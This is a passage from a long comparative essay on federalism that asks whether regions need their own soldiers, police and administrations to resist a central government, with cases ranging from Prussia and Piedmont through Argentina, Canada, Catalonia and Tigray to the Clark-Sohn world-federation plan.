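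These results suggest that monitoring can help the centre identify which favoured state is about to change sides, as well as catch shirkers. A governor who sues or publicly refuses to comply reveals this anyway. The quiet under-enforcement that Tocqueville described is harder to trace to anyone, so better monitoring would undermine it most.

Central governments have used the leader's strategy in practice. De Figueiredo and Weingast describe how Moscow bargained with Russia's regions one at a time in the 1990s, which kept them from combining. Mexico's long-ruling party, the PRI, often cut off money to local governments that the opposition had won. South Carolina was alone when it declared a federal tariff void in 1832. President Andrew Jackson opposed the state but offered the South a federal government that would mostly stay out of the economy, including slavery, so other southern states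 had little reason to join the revolt.

Parties can divide states even when the centre pays none of them, as they divided Texas and Illinois over the National Guard in 2025. A party can also unite states, as in the election of 1800, but rarely all of them, because the president's party usually governs some. So in a two-party federation, some states will often resist the centre, but all of them are unlikely to resist together. Whether partial resistance is enough depends on how much the centre needs from the states that resist.

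It also depends on what those states can withhold. In the model, the centre's only income is what the states hand over, as was true of Congress under the Articles. Today the federal government collects income tax directly from Californians, so their state government could not stop the payments by refusing to cooperate. It can withhold the work of its police and officials, but a state with few of either would have little to withhold. Such a state also could not easily threaten to leave, because the main deterrent is the force the centre would use to stop it, and a state with no soldiers can do little to reduce that deterrent.

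## Strong and weak regional governments when larger states are formed

The states in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model create the centre themselves. In many real unions the centre existed first, as a strong state that absorbed its neighbours and had to decide whether to keep their governments. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that every federal bargain requires two conditions, which Gibson and Falleti (2007) set out in *La unidad a palos*. The politicians who offer the bargain want more territory but lack the strength to conquer it or find conquest distasteful. Those who accept want protection from a foreign threat or a share in some military opportunity abroad.

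If Riker was right, regional armies matter most when the larger state is founded. Neighbours that are hard to conquer would join a federation, while weak ones would be absorbed into a unitary state, where regions have no constitutionally protected powers.

Prussia was much stronger within Germany than Piedmont was within Italy, yet Prussia built a federation and Piedmont built a unitary state (Ziblatt 2004, *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*). Prussia, which had united Germany by 1871, had 57 per cent of the future German Reich's population and 54 per cent of its military spending. The spending figure is rough because it relies on a study of German budgets that stops at 1850, but no other German state came close. Piedmont, which had united most of Italy by 1861, needed French troops to beat Austria in 1859.

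Ziblatt understates Piedmont's strength by giving it 6 per cent of Italy's population. The state was officially the Kingdom of Sardinia, which included Piedmont proper, Liguria and the island of Sardinia. Italy's statistics office, the Direzione generale di Statistica, counted 4.1 million people in those territories at the end of 1861 (*Statistica d'Italia*). That was 19 per cent of the new kingdom's 21.8 million people, or 15 per cent of the roughly 27 million in the whole of geographic Italy. The Kingdom of Sardinia had been larger before it gave Savoy and Nice to France in 1860, with 5.2 million people in 1857 according to Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Sardinia*. The correction narrows the gap between Piedmont and Prussia, but Prussia was still far stronger within the future Germany than Piedmont was within the future Italy.

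### Why Prussia kept its neighbours' governments

In *Structuring the State*, Ziblatt bases his explanation on infrastructural capacity, a term he adapts from Mann. He defines it as the ability to tax, maintain order, regulate society and generally govern.

A capable regional government can negotiate the terms on which it joins a larger state. The larger German states had constitutions, parliaments and modern administrations, so their assemblies could ratify the agreements their ministers signed, and their officials could carry them out. After defeating Austria in 1866, Prussia negotiated a constitution with the north German governments, and in 1871 it extended that constitution to the south with few changes.

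A capable regional government can also provide what the central government wants from unification, mainly taxes, recruits and public order. Prussia would have gained little by replacing Saxon tax collectors who were already doing their job, and it would have had to find, pay and protect the replacements. So it left the state governments in place. In the new Reich, the central government made most of the important laws and state officials carried them out. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg even kept semi-autonomous army units, according to the Frumious Consortium's *Structuring the State by Daniel Ziblatt* (2019).

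Ziblatt's account is close to the dependence version of the capacity claim. Madison valued state governments for their ability to resist the centre, whereas in Ziblatt's account regional governments survive because they supply the centre with taxes and recruits. This makes them less secure, because the centre loses its reason to keep them if it finds another way to get both.

A capable government did not save every German state. Hanover had a constitution, a parliament and a competent administration, but Prussia annexed it in 1866 along with three smaller states. Saxony fought on the same losing side and survived. Ziblatt gives two reasons for the difference, and neither concerns the quality of Saxony's government. Hanover lay between Prussia's eastern and western provinces, and France and Austria insisted on Saxony's independence but not on Hanover's. Part of Riker's argument therefore still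 holds, because Prussia was strong enough to annex Saxony but could not ignore the other great powers.

### The collapse of Tuscany and the Two Sicilies

Some Italian federalists wanted a confederation of princes under the pope, and others, such as the liberal Carlo Cattaneo, wanted a federal republic. Piedmont's prime minister, Camillo di Cavour, also considered a looser union. In July 1858 he and Napoleon III discussed an Italian confederation of four states with the pope as its president.

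The plan needed governments that could last long enough to join. In the spring of 1859, Cavour's envoy in Florence was trying to persuade Tuscany's grand duke, Leopold II, to join an alliance against Austria. On 27 April crowds filled the city, the duke learned that his soldiers would not act against them, and he left that evening without a fight. A provisional government took over and sought Piedmont's protection, and in March 1860 the Tuscans voted for annexation.

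The Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, which covered Sicily and the southern mainland, was larger than Piedmont and had a larger army. In May 1860 Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily with about a thousand volunteers. Peasants rose against the government, local officials and police abandoned their posts, and within a month the king's troops had given up Palermo. King Francis II then restored a constitution and sought the alliance with Piedmont that Cavour had proposed earlier, but by then he had little to offer. Garibaldi reached Naples by train on 7 September, ahead of most of his men and a day after the king had left.

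Piedmont used its own laws and officials where regional governments were lacking. In 1861 the new Italian parliament rejected a plan for self-governing regions, and prefects appointed by the central government supervised the provinces. Without regional governments, the state needed many soldiers to keep control. At its peak in the 1860s, the war against rebels and bandits in the south occupied around 100,000 soldiers.

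The 1861 census volume contains some independent evidence for Ziblatt's view of these states, since counting people is a basic test of administrative capacity. Piedmont counted everyone by name on a single night at the end of 1857. Naples last made a direct count in 1824, Sicily in 1831 and Tuscany in 1841, and after that they estimated their populations from births and deaths. The Papal States began a count in 1853 and took until 1857 to finish it. The new kingdom's statistics office had good reason to disparage its predecessors' figures, but the dates still give Ziblatt's view some support.

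### Objections and other European cases

Jenna Bednar, in a review of *Structuring the State*, finds the central argument persuasive but the measurement loose. Ziblatt proposes to judge regional capacity by how rationalised and institutionalised a state was and how deeply it was embedded in society. She objects that he leaves these terms "essentially undefined" in his opening chapter and falls back on the shorthand of whether a state was constitutional, parliamentary and administratively modern. Coding such qualities from historical records also requires considerable judgement. Bednar thinks these criticisms "can be set aside" because he assembles the evidence so carefully, though she adds that the data divide the two countries less sharply than his argument does.

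A region with its own constitution and parliament already looks a lot like a member of a federation, so it is not very surprising that such regions ended up in one. Taxes, conscription and control of the population, which Ziblatt also measures, are better evidence because a region could do well on all three without a parliament. He reports that they correlate only weakly with income per head, so they probably aren't just a sign of wealth.

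Ziblatt's rule that federations form where regions already have capable governments fits sixteen of the seventeen European countries in his sample. Switzerland in 1848, Germany in 1871 and Austria in 1920 were founded as federations, and in all three the regions already had their own parliaments, constitutions and administrations. The other fourteen became unitary states. Of those, only Denmark in 1849 had modern regional parliaments, and Ziblatt suggests that it stayed unitary because nobody there was promoting federal ideas. With so few federations, this is good evidence that capable regions are a precondition for founding a federation, but rather thin evidence that they cause it.

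Gibson and Falleti's work on Argentina suggests another explanation for the contrast between Germany and Italy. They expect a dominant province to prefer a unitary state and, if it cannot get one, to settle for "hegemonic federalism", in which it controls the central government. Prussia benefited from such an arrangement. Its king became emperor, and it had enough votes in the chamber of state governments to block any constitutional amendment. Piedmont could not have counted on the same control. In the 1861 census, the former Two Sicilies had 9.2 million people, more than twice as many as Piedmont, so keeping that kingdom intact would have given Piedmont a much larger partner. Cavour might have been wary of such a partner however well it governed itself.

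Ziblatt's theory concerns how federations begin and, as Bednar points out, does not cover what sustains them. Bednar also notes that Germany has since become more centralised while Italy has moved towards federalism in practice. Japan, Argentina and Brazil are more useful on what sustains federalism, because regions in all three had real armies and treasuries before the central government disarmed them.

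### Japan's domains, 1868 to 1877

Japan's regions were strong in most of the ways Ziblatt describes, although they had no elected parliaments and Japan was never a federation. In the 1860s some 270 lords ruled domains under the shogun, the country's hereditary military ruler. Each lord had samurai soldiers, collected taxes in rice, and kept his own registers of land and people. In 1868 a few south-western domains, led by Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. The new government had hardly any troops apart from theirs.

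The men who ran Japan's Meiji government were mostly samurai from a few domains, and they dismantled the lords' power in stages. In 1869 they persuaded four leading lords to return their registers of land and people to the emperor, and then ordered the rest to do the same. The lords stayed on as governors of their old domains and kept their armies for the time being. Early in 1871 Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa contributed up to 10,000 men to an Imperial Guard in Tokyo. That August, with this force at hand, the government abolished the domains and replaced them with prefectures under appointed officials. It dissolved the domain armies and ordered the lords to move to Tokyo.

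No lord took up arms to stop the abolition of Japan's domains in 1871. The central government had made the change easy to accept by letting each lord keep an income of about a tenth of his domain's revenue and by taking on the domains' debts and the stipends owed to their samurai. Many domains were nearly bankrupt, and several had already asked to be dissolved.

In 1873 the government introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's monopoly on military service. It also introduced a uniform land tax payable in cash. Three years later it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for government bonds, which left many of them much poorer.

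Satsuma, by then part of Kagoshima prefecture, had held out against much of this. Its governor was a local man who sent almost no taxes to Tokyo, and followers of Saigō Takamori filled many of the local offices. Saigō had led the Imperial Guard in 1871 but left the government two years later. In January 1877 the government tried to remove weapons from the arsenals at Kagoshima, and Saigō's followers seized them. Saigō then marched north with well over 10,000 men. The government sent more than 60,000, many of them conscripts, and won the war in September. Samurai in other regions had rebelled in 1874 and 1876, but separately, so the army had defeated them one at a time.

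### Buenos Aires, 1880

In Argentina, support for a strong central government came mainly from the weaker provinces. After independence, the province of Buenos Aires controlled the main port and its customs revenue, and from 1831 to 1852 it dominated a loose confederation. Gibson and Falleti argue that the other provinces learned from this that decentralisation allowed their richest neighbour to dominate them. They therefore came to support a central government strong enough to restrain Buenos Aires.

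Contrary to Riker's theory, Gibson and Falleti find that no foreign threat drove Argentina's pact of 1831 or its federal constitution of 1853. But they agree with him that federalism came from a military stalemate, in which Buenos Aires repeatedly tried and failed to impose a unitary state.

Argentina's 1853 constitution gave customs duties to the central government. Buenos Aires refused to join until it had beaten the other provinces' army in 1861. Its governor, Bartolomé Mitre, then became president. From 1868, a coalition of the other provinces gradually took control of the central government from Buenos Aires.

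The two sides fought over the presidential election of 1880, in which Julio Roca, the war minister, who had allies throughout the interior, ran against Carlos Tejedor, the governor of Buenos Aires (Sabato 2008, *Milicias, ciudadanía y revolución*). The two sides also disagreed about who commanded the National Guard, a militia that in principle included every adult male citizen. By law it ultimately answered to the national government, but in practice the provinces controlled it.

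In September 1879 Tejedor reorganised the province's Guard and called up 600 "volunteers" to drill in the city. *El poder central y la conquista de la Guardia Nacional* (Codesido, 2023) describes the legal argument that followed. Tejedor's side cited the militias of the American states. The interior minister, Domingo Sarmiento, replied that only Congress could organise the Guard and that provinces could only appoint its officers and see to its discipline. In October Congress barred provinces from calling out the Guard for drill without the national government's permission, and from organising their police along military lines. Tejedor's supporters got around the ban by forming shooting clubs and volunteer fire brigades.

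Roca, who by then had the support of nearly every provincial government except those of Buenos Aires and Corrientes, won the election. Tejedor's side alleged fraud and prepared for war, and on 20 and 21 June 1880 the army beat the Buenos Aires militia in two bloody battles. Codesido cites the historian Tulio Halperín Donghi, who judged that Buenos Aires had gone to war in the vain hope of reversing a political defeat.

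The victors separated the city of Buenos Aires from its province and made it the federal capital, so the province lost its port and its seat of government. They confiscated so many weapons, including 24 Krupp cannon, that the national arsenal ran out of room. On 20 October 1880 Congress banned the provinces from forming military bodies under any name.

Provinces kept armed battalions despite the ban, describing them as police, prison guards, firemen or mounted gendarmes. Some lasted into the twentieth century. Cucchi's *Estado, política y cuestión militar entre 1880 y 1890* examines how presidents and war ministers, especially Roca, reorganised the country's military forces after the crisis. They did not enforce the ban everywhere. In 1885 the acting war minister admitted that the battalions broke the law, but he thought it unwise to dissolve them while they posed no threat to the national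 government, because the law was meant to prevent rebellion.

### São Paulo, 1932

Brazil's constitution of 1891 gave the states more independence than Argentina's provinces had. The Brazilian states taxed exports, borrowed abroad and maintained their own forces. São Paulo, rich from coffee, brought in French officers from 1906 to train its Força Pública. Although officially a police force, the Força Pública was in practice a small army, and it acquired artillery and aircraft.

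In Brazil, the states' own police forces did not stop the centre from taking over their governments. In 1930 Getúlio Vargas, who had governed Rio Grande do Sul, seized the presidency with the help of rebel army officers and the forces of several states. He closed the state legislatures and replaced almost all the governors with "interventors" he chose himself. A decree of 1931 forbade states to equip their police with artillery or aircraft, or to spend more than a tenth of their ordinary budgets on police. States also needed federal permission to borrow abroad.

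São Paulo rebelled in July 1932 and demanded a return to constitutional government. Its leaders had counted on Rio Grande do Sul and Minas Gerais, two other powerful states, but both governments stayed with Vargas and sent troops against São Paulo. The state's Força Pública, some army units and tens of thousands of volunteers held out for almost three months, until the force's commanders negotiated their own surrender.

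Vargas then made concessions. He appointed a civilian from São Paulo to govern the state and let the election of a constituent assembly go ahead in 1933. The constitution of 1934 restored elected state governments, but it made the state forces a reserve of the army and gave the central government the power to regulate their organisation and training. A law of 1936 denied them artillery, aircraft and tanks. In 1937 Vargas took control of Rio Grande do Sul's force, and the state's governor fled to Uruguay. A few weeks later Vargas made himself dictator and abolished state autonomy.

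### Which powers went first

The three centres took over soldiers, taxes and appointments in different orders.

| Country | Soldiers | Taxes | Appointment of regional leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Government dissolves the domain armies, 1871 | National land tax, 1873 | Lords become appointees, 1869; officials replace them, 1871 |
| Argentina | Ban on provincial forces, 1880 | Customs duties go to the centre, early 1860s; provinces give up more taxes for a share of the proceeds, 1935 | Centre replaces governors case by case |
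| Brazil | Limits on weapons, 1931; army reserve, 1934 | States keep most of their own taxes | Interventors, 1930 and again in 1937 |

If regions need their own forces and offices to keep their authority, they should lose those forces and offices before they lose their authority. None of the three cases follows that order neatly. Japan's lords gave up their legal authority in 1869, two years before they lost their armies. São Paulo lost its elected government while its army was intact, then regained one for a few years after the army was defeated. Argentina's provinces did lose their soldiers first, but they kept most of their civil authority.

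Regional armies had also helped to create the central governments that later disarmed them. Satsuma and Chōshū put Japan's new rulers in power, Buenos Aires did the same for Mitre, and Rio Grande do Sul for Vargas. An ambitious state can use its force to check the central government or to capture it, and whoever captures it has good reason to prevent others from trying. The regions that resisted later, Satsuma, Buenos Aires and São Paulo, were among the strongest in their countries but fought with few allies or none. Their lack of allies illustrates the coordination problem in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model. Having an army may have made this problem worse by tempting a region to fight before it had found partners.

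Regions in Argentina and Brazil kept much more autonomy than those in Japan, where the central government appointed prefectural governors until 1947. Argentina's provinces kept their own constitutions, elected governors, courts and police. Gibson and Falleti describe the system after 1880 as a centralised but plural federalism. The provinces together supervised the national government, and even the poorest were well represented in it, but it had wide discretion over each individual province. Presidents often used this discretion. The constitution allows the national government to "intervene" in a province and replace its authorities, and it has done so well over a hundred times.

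Brazil's states recovered their elected governments after Vargas fell in 1945, lost the direct election of governors under the military regime that began in 1964, and regained it in 1982. Opposition candidates won São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais that year. The new governors had offices, budgets and electorates that the generals did not control, and they helped lead the mass campaign of 1984 for direct presidential elections. The proposal fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in Congress. But in January 1985 the electoral college chose an opposition candidate, Tancredo Neves, who had been governor of Minas Gerais until the previous August, and military rule ended two months later.

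Argentina and Brazil therefore returned to federalism without regional armies, as the substitution version would allow. A defender of the necessity version could reply that the interruptions to federalism are the more important evidence, since disarmed provinces could do nothing about Argentina's six military coups between 1930 and 1976. But before 1880, armed provinces had brought Argentina decades of civil war rather than stable self-government. Neither case shows what happens to regions that lose their police and administration as well as their armies, because Argentina's provinces and Brazil's states kept large police forces and most of their civil servants throughout.

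## Whether a federation can last when its members have no force of their own

The provinces of Canada and Austria come closer to having no force of their own. They have no soldiers, and the police in much of Canada and all of Austria work for the federal government. If federal safeguards cannot work unless regions have their own force, these provinces should have lost most of their authority by now.

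### Canada's contract police

Eight of Canada's ten provinces (all but Ontario and Quebec) hire a federal force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), for provincial policing. Public Safety Canada's *Contract Policing* (2019) counts 13,723 officers on contract work, more than 70 per cent of the force. They police about 22 per cent of the country's people and 75 per cent of its land. According to the RCMP, provinces pay 70 per cent of the cost under agreements that run until 2032, although either side can end one earlier by giving notice.

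A provincial minister sets the RCMP's priorities for policing the province, while the federal government controls the force's internal management. During a violent loggers' strike in 1959, Newfoundland asked for 50 more RCMP officers. The federal justice minister refused to send them, and the RCMP's commissioner resigned in protest. Alberta used its power to set priorities in 2022, when its justice minister told the RCMP that confiscating newly banned rifles for the federal government was not a provincial priority. So a province that relies on federal police can still try to withhold cooperation from the federal government, but it can't be sure of having those police in an emergency.

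Several Canadian provinces once had police forces of their own and gave them up, largely to save money. Alberta disbanded its provincial police in 1932, and British Columbia did the same in 1950. Their authority did not shrink afterwards, contrary to what one would expect if provinces needed their own force to keep it. The provinces went on to build public health insurance and large university systems, and the federal government has not used its constitutional power to disallow provincial laws since 1943.

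Canada is weaker evidence than it first appears, because provinces and cities still employ most of its police. Statistics Canada's *Police personnel and expenditures in Canada, 2025* (2026) counted 75,107 officers in May 2025, about a quarter of them in the federal RCMP. Ontario and Quebec have large forces, and the smaller provinces may benefit from the federal government's reluctance to provoke those two. Saskatchewan is closer to a real test. The RCMP polices 45 per cent of its people and over 99 per cent of its land, according to a senator's question in the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026), yet the province has essentially the same powers as Ontario.

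Some western provincial governments now want more police of their own. Alberta created the Alberta Sheriffs Police Service in July 2025, and a law of April 2026 allows all staff of the Alberta Sheriffs, the province's existing peace officers, to move into it, according to the Government of Alberta's *Building a modern police service*. The radio station Play 103.7 reported that there were about 1,200 such staff and that roughly half of the sheriffs could become police officers after about six weeks of extra training. The premier said the service would not entirely replace the RCMP (Global News, 2025), but municipalities may hire it instead. An August 2026 job advertisement, the Government of Alberta's *Constable*, described the service as not yet operational.

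Others have moved faster. Grande Prairie, an Alberta city of about 71,000 people, completed its switch from the RCMP to a municipal force on 21 October 2026, two years early (The Canadian Press, *Police service officially replaces RCMP in northern Alberta city*, 2026). Saskatchewan's new marshals service had been working for about a year by June (D'Souza Butts, *Who are the Saskatchewan Marshals*, 2026).

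The federal government has done little to stop any of this. In March 2025 the outgoing prime minister, Justin Trudeau, even recommended that the RCMP withdraw from contract policing, though the Union of British Columbia Municipalities' *Update on the future of RCMP Contract Policing* says that the government is willing to renegotiate the agreements. If the federal government valued the contracts as a way to control the provinces, it would probably not consider giving them up.

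### Austria, and the one time a Land was attacked

Austria's nine Länder have no police, though some towns have small guards. The interior ministry in Vienna commands a federal force of about 30,000 officers, with a directorate in each Land. The minister needs the Land governor's agreement to appoint the director, but the governor does not command the officers. The Länder do have many officials, and their governors direct much of the work of carrying out federal law. Austria is therefore good evidence that a federation can last without regional soldiers and police, but not that it can last without regional administration, which Austria has always had.

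A defender of the necessity version can reply that neither country has faced a centre determined to abolish its provinces, so their survival proves little. This is true of Canada, but Austria did face such a centre before 1945.

In March 1933 Austria's chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, shut down the federal parliament and began to rule by decree. Vienna, which is a Land as well as a city, had a Social Democratic government that opposed him, but he controlled the city's police. The Social Democrats had an armed party militia, which he banned. In February 1934 its remaining members fought the army and police for several days, and the army shelled blocks of council flats. Dollfuss replaced the mayor with a commissioner and brought the other Länder under central control with a new constitution.

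So the only time an Austrian Land faced such a centre, it had no police and lost. This supports the necessity version, but it doesn't show that a police force would have saved Vienna. Prussia had one of the largest police forces in Europe, yet it had fallen without a fight two years earlier.

### Why Prussia's police did not fight

Prussia covered about two thirds of Germany, and its government commanded 90,000 police, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Martial Law Declared in Prussia* (1932). By comparison, the Treaty of Versailles limited the whole German army to 100,000 men. Prussia's Social Democratic leaders were among the last powerful defenders of the republic.

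On 20 July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed Prussia's ministers under an emergency decree signed by President Paul von Hindenburg, and made himself commissioner for Prussia. His pretext was that they had failed to keep order. Three days earlier, rioting in Altona had killed 17 people, and his government blamed the Communists. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1932) called the pretext "transparent enough", since Papen could hardly have dismissed the ministers for being too soft on the Nazis. Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, declared that he would yield only to force. He left his office that evening when Papen's appointees arrived with a few police officers.

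The ministers were politically weak. They had lost their majority in April, and German History in Documents and Images' *Election for the Prussian State Parliament (Landtag) in Berlin (April 24, 1932)* explains that they stayed on as caretakers only because the opposing parties could not form a government. The decree also made obedience to Papen look lawful. Severing could not be sure how many of his officers would defy the president and fire on soldiers. The army also had artillery, while the police had little heavier than machine guns.

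The Prussian ministers also could not expect much help. A general strike had defeated a coup in 1920, but by 1932 about six million Germans were out of work, so strikers would have been easy to replace. *The Weimar Republic*, a history site, attributes the lack of an open revolt to divisions among the workers and the army's readiness to suppress one. Bavaria and Baden joined Prussia's lawsuit but sent no one to defend its government. The Social Democrats put their hopes in the court and in the national election due on 31 July.

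The election made the Nazis the largest party. In October the court ruled that the old ministers could still represent Prussia in the chamber of state governments, but it left the administration and police with the commissioner. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry. He purged the police and enlisted about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly from the Nazi paramilitaries. The force that was supposed to protect Prussia from a hostile central government became one of that government's most useful assets, and a smaller or more scattered force would have been less useful to it.

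### Catalonia's police and the courts

Spain's regions have elected governments with constitutional powers, although the country does not call itself a federation. Catalonia also has its own police force, the Mossos d'Esquadra, which had about 17,000 officers in 2017. When the Catalan government held an independence referendum on 1 October that year, against the orders of Spain's courts, the Mossos closed some polling stations but mostly avoided confronting voters. The Spanish government had sent in thousands of national police and Civil Guards, who used force at other stations.

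The Catalan parliament declared independence on 27 October. Within hours the Spanish senate authorised direct rule, and Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy dismissed the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, and his ministers. Rajoy also dismissed the head of the Mossos, Josep Lluís Trapero. The officers accepted their new chain of command, and no armed clash followed.

Puigdemont, who left for Belgium, said that he wanted to avoid violence. He probably couldn't have used force anyway. The Mossos, the Catalan police, answered to Spanish judges as well as to the Catalan government, and Trapero, their former chief, later testified that they had prepared a plan to arrest Puigdemont if a judge ordered it. Catalans were also divided. In the election that Rajoy called for December, parties supporting independence won a majority of seats with just under half of the vote. No major foreign government recognised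 the new state.

Catalonia fared much better than Prussia. Direct rule ended in June 2018, when a new Catalan government took office, again led by supporters of independence and still with its own police, the Mossos. Force explains little of the difference, since neither region's police fought. Rajoy wanted to stop a secession and called an election he could lose, while Papen was trying to replace the republic with an authoritarian state.

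Both cases suggest that a regional force is not enough. Even a regional government that employs thousands of armed officers needs them to believe that its orders are lawful and the centre's are not. Madison expected the militia's officers to be loyal to their states, but modern police officers swear to uphold a constitution and rely on courts to interpret it.

### Ethiopia's regional armies

Tigray's leaders did fight, and they had far more men than the Mossos. Ethiopia's 1995 constitution gives its ethnically based regions the right to run their own police, and even to secede. From about 2007 the regions also built "special forces", paramilitary units with army-style training and no clear basis in the constitution. By 2020 Tigray's forces numbered up to 250,000, including village militias, according to one widely used estimate. The federal army had roughly 140,000 soldiers, but it also had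 aircraft and much more heavy equipment.

Tigray's ruling party had dominated the federal government until Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018. When Abiy's government postponed the 2020 national election because of the pandemic, Tigray held a regional election anyway. Each government then declared the other illegitimate. On the night of 3 November, Tigrayan forces attacked the federal army's bases in the region, saying they were preventing an invasion. Abiy ordered an offensive in response.

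The federal army took Tigray's capital, Mekelle, within a month, with help from Eritrea and from the special forces of the neighbouring Amhara region. Tigrayan forces recaptured the city in June 2021 and by November were within about 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa, before drone strikes and long supply lines forced them back. The war ended with an agreement signed in Pretoria on 2 November 2022. Estimates of the death toll, including deaths from hunger and lack of medical care, reach several hundred thousand.

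Tigray's forces saved its leaders from complete defeat and gave them some bargaining power. But the region had to accept disarmament and an interim government approved by Abiy, and Amhara forces kept control of western Tigray. Regional armies did not unite against the federal government, and Amhara's fought on the government's side, which is an extreme form of the coordination problem.

In April 2023 the federal government ordered every region's special forces to dissolve. Their members could join the federal army, the federal police or the ordinary regional police. Most regions complied. In Amhara, protests and gunfights broke out because many people expected Tigray to keep its weapons and try to retake the disputed land. Thousands of special forces members deserted and took their rifles to Fano, a loose movement of Amhara militias that had also fought on the federal side. Fano briefly seized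 several towns that August, and the government declared a state of emergency.

The insurgency in Amhara continued into 2026. Tigray's disarmament stalled, partly because the army had not returned the western districts. The region's ruling party split into armed factions. In January 2026 federal and Tigrayan troops clashed again, and the national airline suspended flights to Tigray for several days.

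This is the clearest evidence in any of the cases that regional forces can be dangerous. They allowed a dispute over an election date to become a war between armies. Yet removing them was dangerous too, because no region wanted to disarm before its neighbour did. The central government had also just used one region's army against another, so it would have struggled to convince both that it would protect them.

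### Iraqi Kurdistan

Iraq's Kurdistan Region has had more success with an army. Its soldiers, the peshmerga, number well over 100,000, and Iraq's 2005 constitution allows the region its own guards. In practice, the two main Kurdish parties have each commanded their own units, which make up most of the force. The region began governing itself in 1991, when Saddam Hussein's troops withdrew after an uprising and American, British and French aircraft kept his air force away. The peshmerga had fought Baghdad for decades before that without winning lasting autonomy, so the region owes much of its success to foreign protection.

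When the Iraqi army fled from the Islamic State in 2014, Kurdish peshmerga forces occupied the oil city of Kirkuk and other territory claimed by both Baghdad and the Kurdistan Region. In September 2017 the region held a referendum in which about 93 per cent of voters chose independence. Iraqi troops and allied militias entered Kirkuk on 16 October and took it within a day. Commanders from one of the two main Kurdish parties had withdrawn, apparently after a deal with Baghdad, and the other party's forces could not hold the city without them. The Kurds lost most of the disputed land in under a week.

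The Iraqi advance stopped near the boundary of the recognised Kurdistan Region, after peshmerga units had begun to resist and the United States had called for a halt. The peshmerga probably protected the region's core by making further conquest harder, but they could not protect gains that Baghdad badly wanted and that only half of the force would defend.

Baghdad has since put more pressure on the region through money than through force. It has withheld budget payments, and in 2022 Iraq's federal court struck down the law under which the region exported its own oil. Many Kurdish public employees, including peshmerga, have gone months without pay. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?*, a summary of a 2026 article by the legal scholar James Gardner, argues that regions that depend on discretionary transfers are poorly placed to resist the central government, whatever their formal powers.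 That seems true even of a region with an army. Saskatchewan has no army, but it is in some ways safer than Kurdistan because it raises most of its own revenue and can rely on independent courts.

### The Clark and Sohn plan

In *World Peace through World Law*, first published in 1958, the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn designed something like a federation whose members all have police but no soldiers, and nobody outside to help them. They proposed amending the United Nations Charter so that all countries would disarm over ten years. According to Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, only a World Peace Force would then have arms, though countries could keep lightly armed police for internal order. The plan capped these police at two officers per 1,000 people and 500,000 per country. Canada, with 1.8 per 1,000, would already comply.

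The world force would have up to 600,000 full-time volunteers and, in the plan's later editions, a reserve of up to 1.2 million. At today's world population of about 8.3 billion, the caps would allow the members roughly 11.5 million police in total.

| Who resists | Members' police | World force | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members, against the full-time force | 11.5 million | 600,000 | 19 to 1 for the members |
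| All members, against the force and its full reserve | 11.5 million | 1.8 million | 6 to 1 for the members |
| One of the largest members alone | 500,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 to 1 for the world force |
| A member the size of Canada alone | 83,000 | 600,000 | 7 to 1 for the world force |

The first ratio falls within the range that Madison calculated for the American militias, but it is much less reassuring here because police with pistols and rifles would face aircraft and armoured vehicles. Sohn had gone further in 1955, calling for a UN police force with enough atomic weapons to offset any bombs the great powers might hide, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955). The members would also have to act together, and nothing in the other cases suggests that nearly two hundred of them would.

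The planners meant to prevent resistance. The United States government's disarmament programme, *Freedom From War* (1961), would have reduced national forces as a UN Peace Force grew, until no country could challenge that force. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) adapts Clark and Sohn's plan and doubles the maximum size of the force and its reserve. It spreads bases and weapons across 11 to 20 regions, so that no group of countries could gain an advantage by seizing those in one place. No country could supply more than 5 per cent of the troops. That rule would make it hard for one country to capture the force, but few of the soldiers sent against a country would be its own citizens, who might refuse to fire on their own people.

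Clark and Sohn relied on law to keep this force within its limits. Ayusawa, in *World Peace Through World Law*, lists the main safeguards, which include a bill of rights and a rule limiting the world body's powers to matters directly related to peace. But Baratta notes that the plan also made the charter easier to amend so that those powers could grow. The members would be in much the same position as Austria's Länder, except that a world federation would have no neighbouring states.

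The world force would still be too small to govern a country that refused to obey. A common military rule of thumb is that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. By that measure, 600,000 soldiers could control about 30 million people, and the full reserve would raise this to 90 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's population. Everywhere else, the world government would need the members' own police and officials to carry out its orders.

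## Federal laws that failed without state enforcement: fugitive slaves, alcohol and cannabis

If a central government needs its members' police and officials to carry out its measures, the members can block those measures without using force. In *Federalist 46*, Madison predicted that an unpopular federal measure would meet public unease, "refusal to co-operate with the officers of the Union", disapproval from the governor and obstructive state laws. He thought these would be serious obstacles in a large state, and that the federal government would hardly be willing to face them if several neighbouring states agreed. He admitted that states could obstruct a justified measure in the same way.

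Three days earlier, in *Federalist 45*, Madison had explained why the states' refusal to cooperate would hurt the federal government. It would employ far fewer people than the states, and he expected state officers to collect most of its internal taxes. He called the state governments "constituent and essential parts of the federal government" and said the federal government was not essential to them.

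Hamilton thought state officials would strengthen the federal government. He pointed out in *Federalist 27* that the constitution bound them by oath to uphold federal law. He therefore expected that the federal government would seldom need soldiers, because state courts and magistrates would be "rendered auxiliary to the enforcement of its laws".

Congress relied on state officers less than either man expected, and it set up a federal customs service and courts in 1789. But for most of the nineteenth century the federal government had few police beyond its marshals and often hired private detectives, according to Trevor Gardner's *Immigrant Sanctuary as the "Old Normal"* (2019). The government would therefore need the states' help to enforce any law that reached deep into daily life.

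### The anti-commandeering rule

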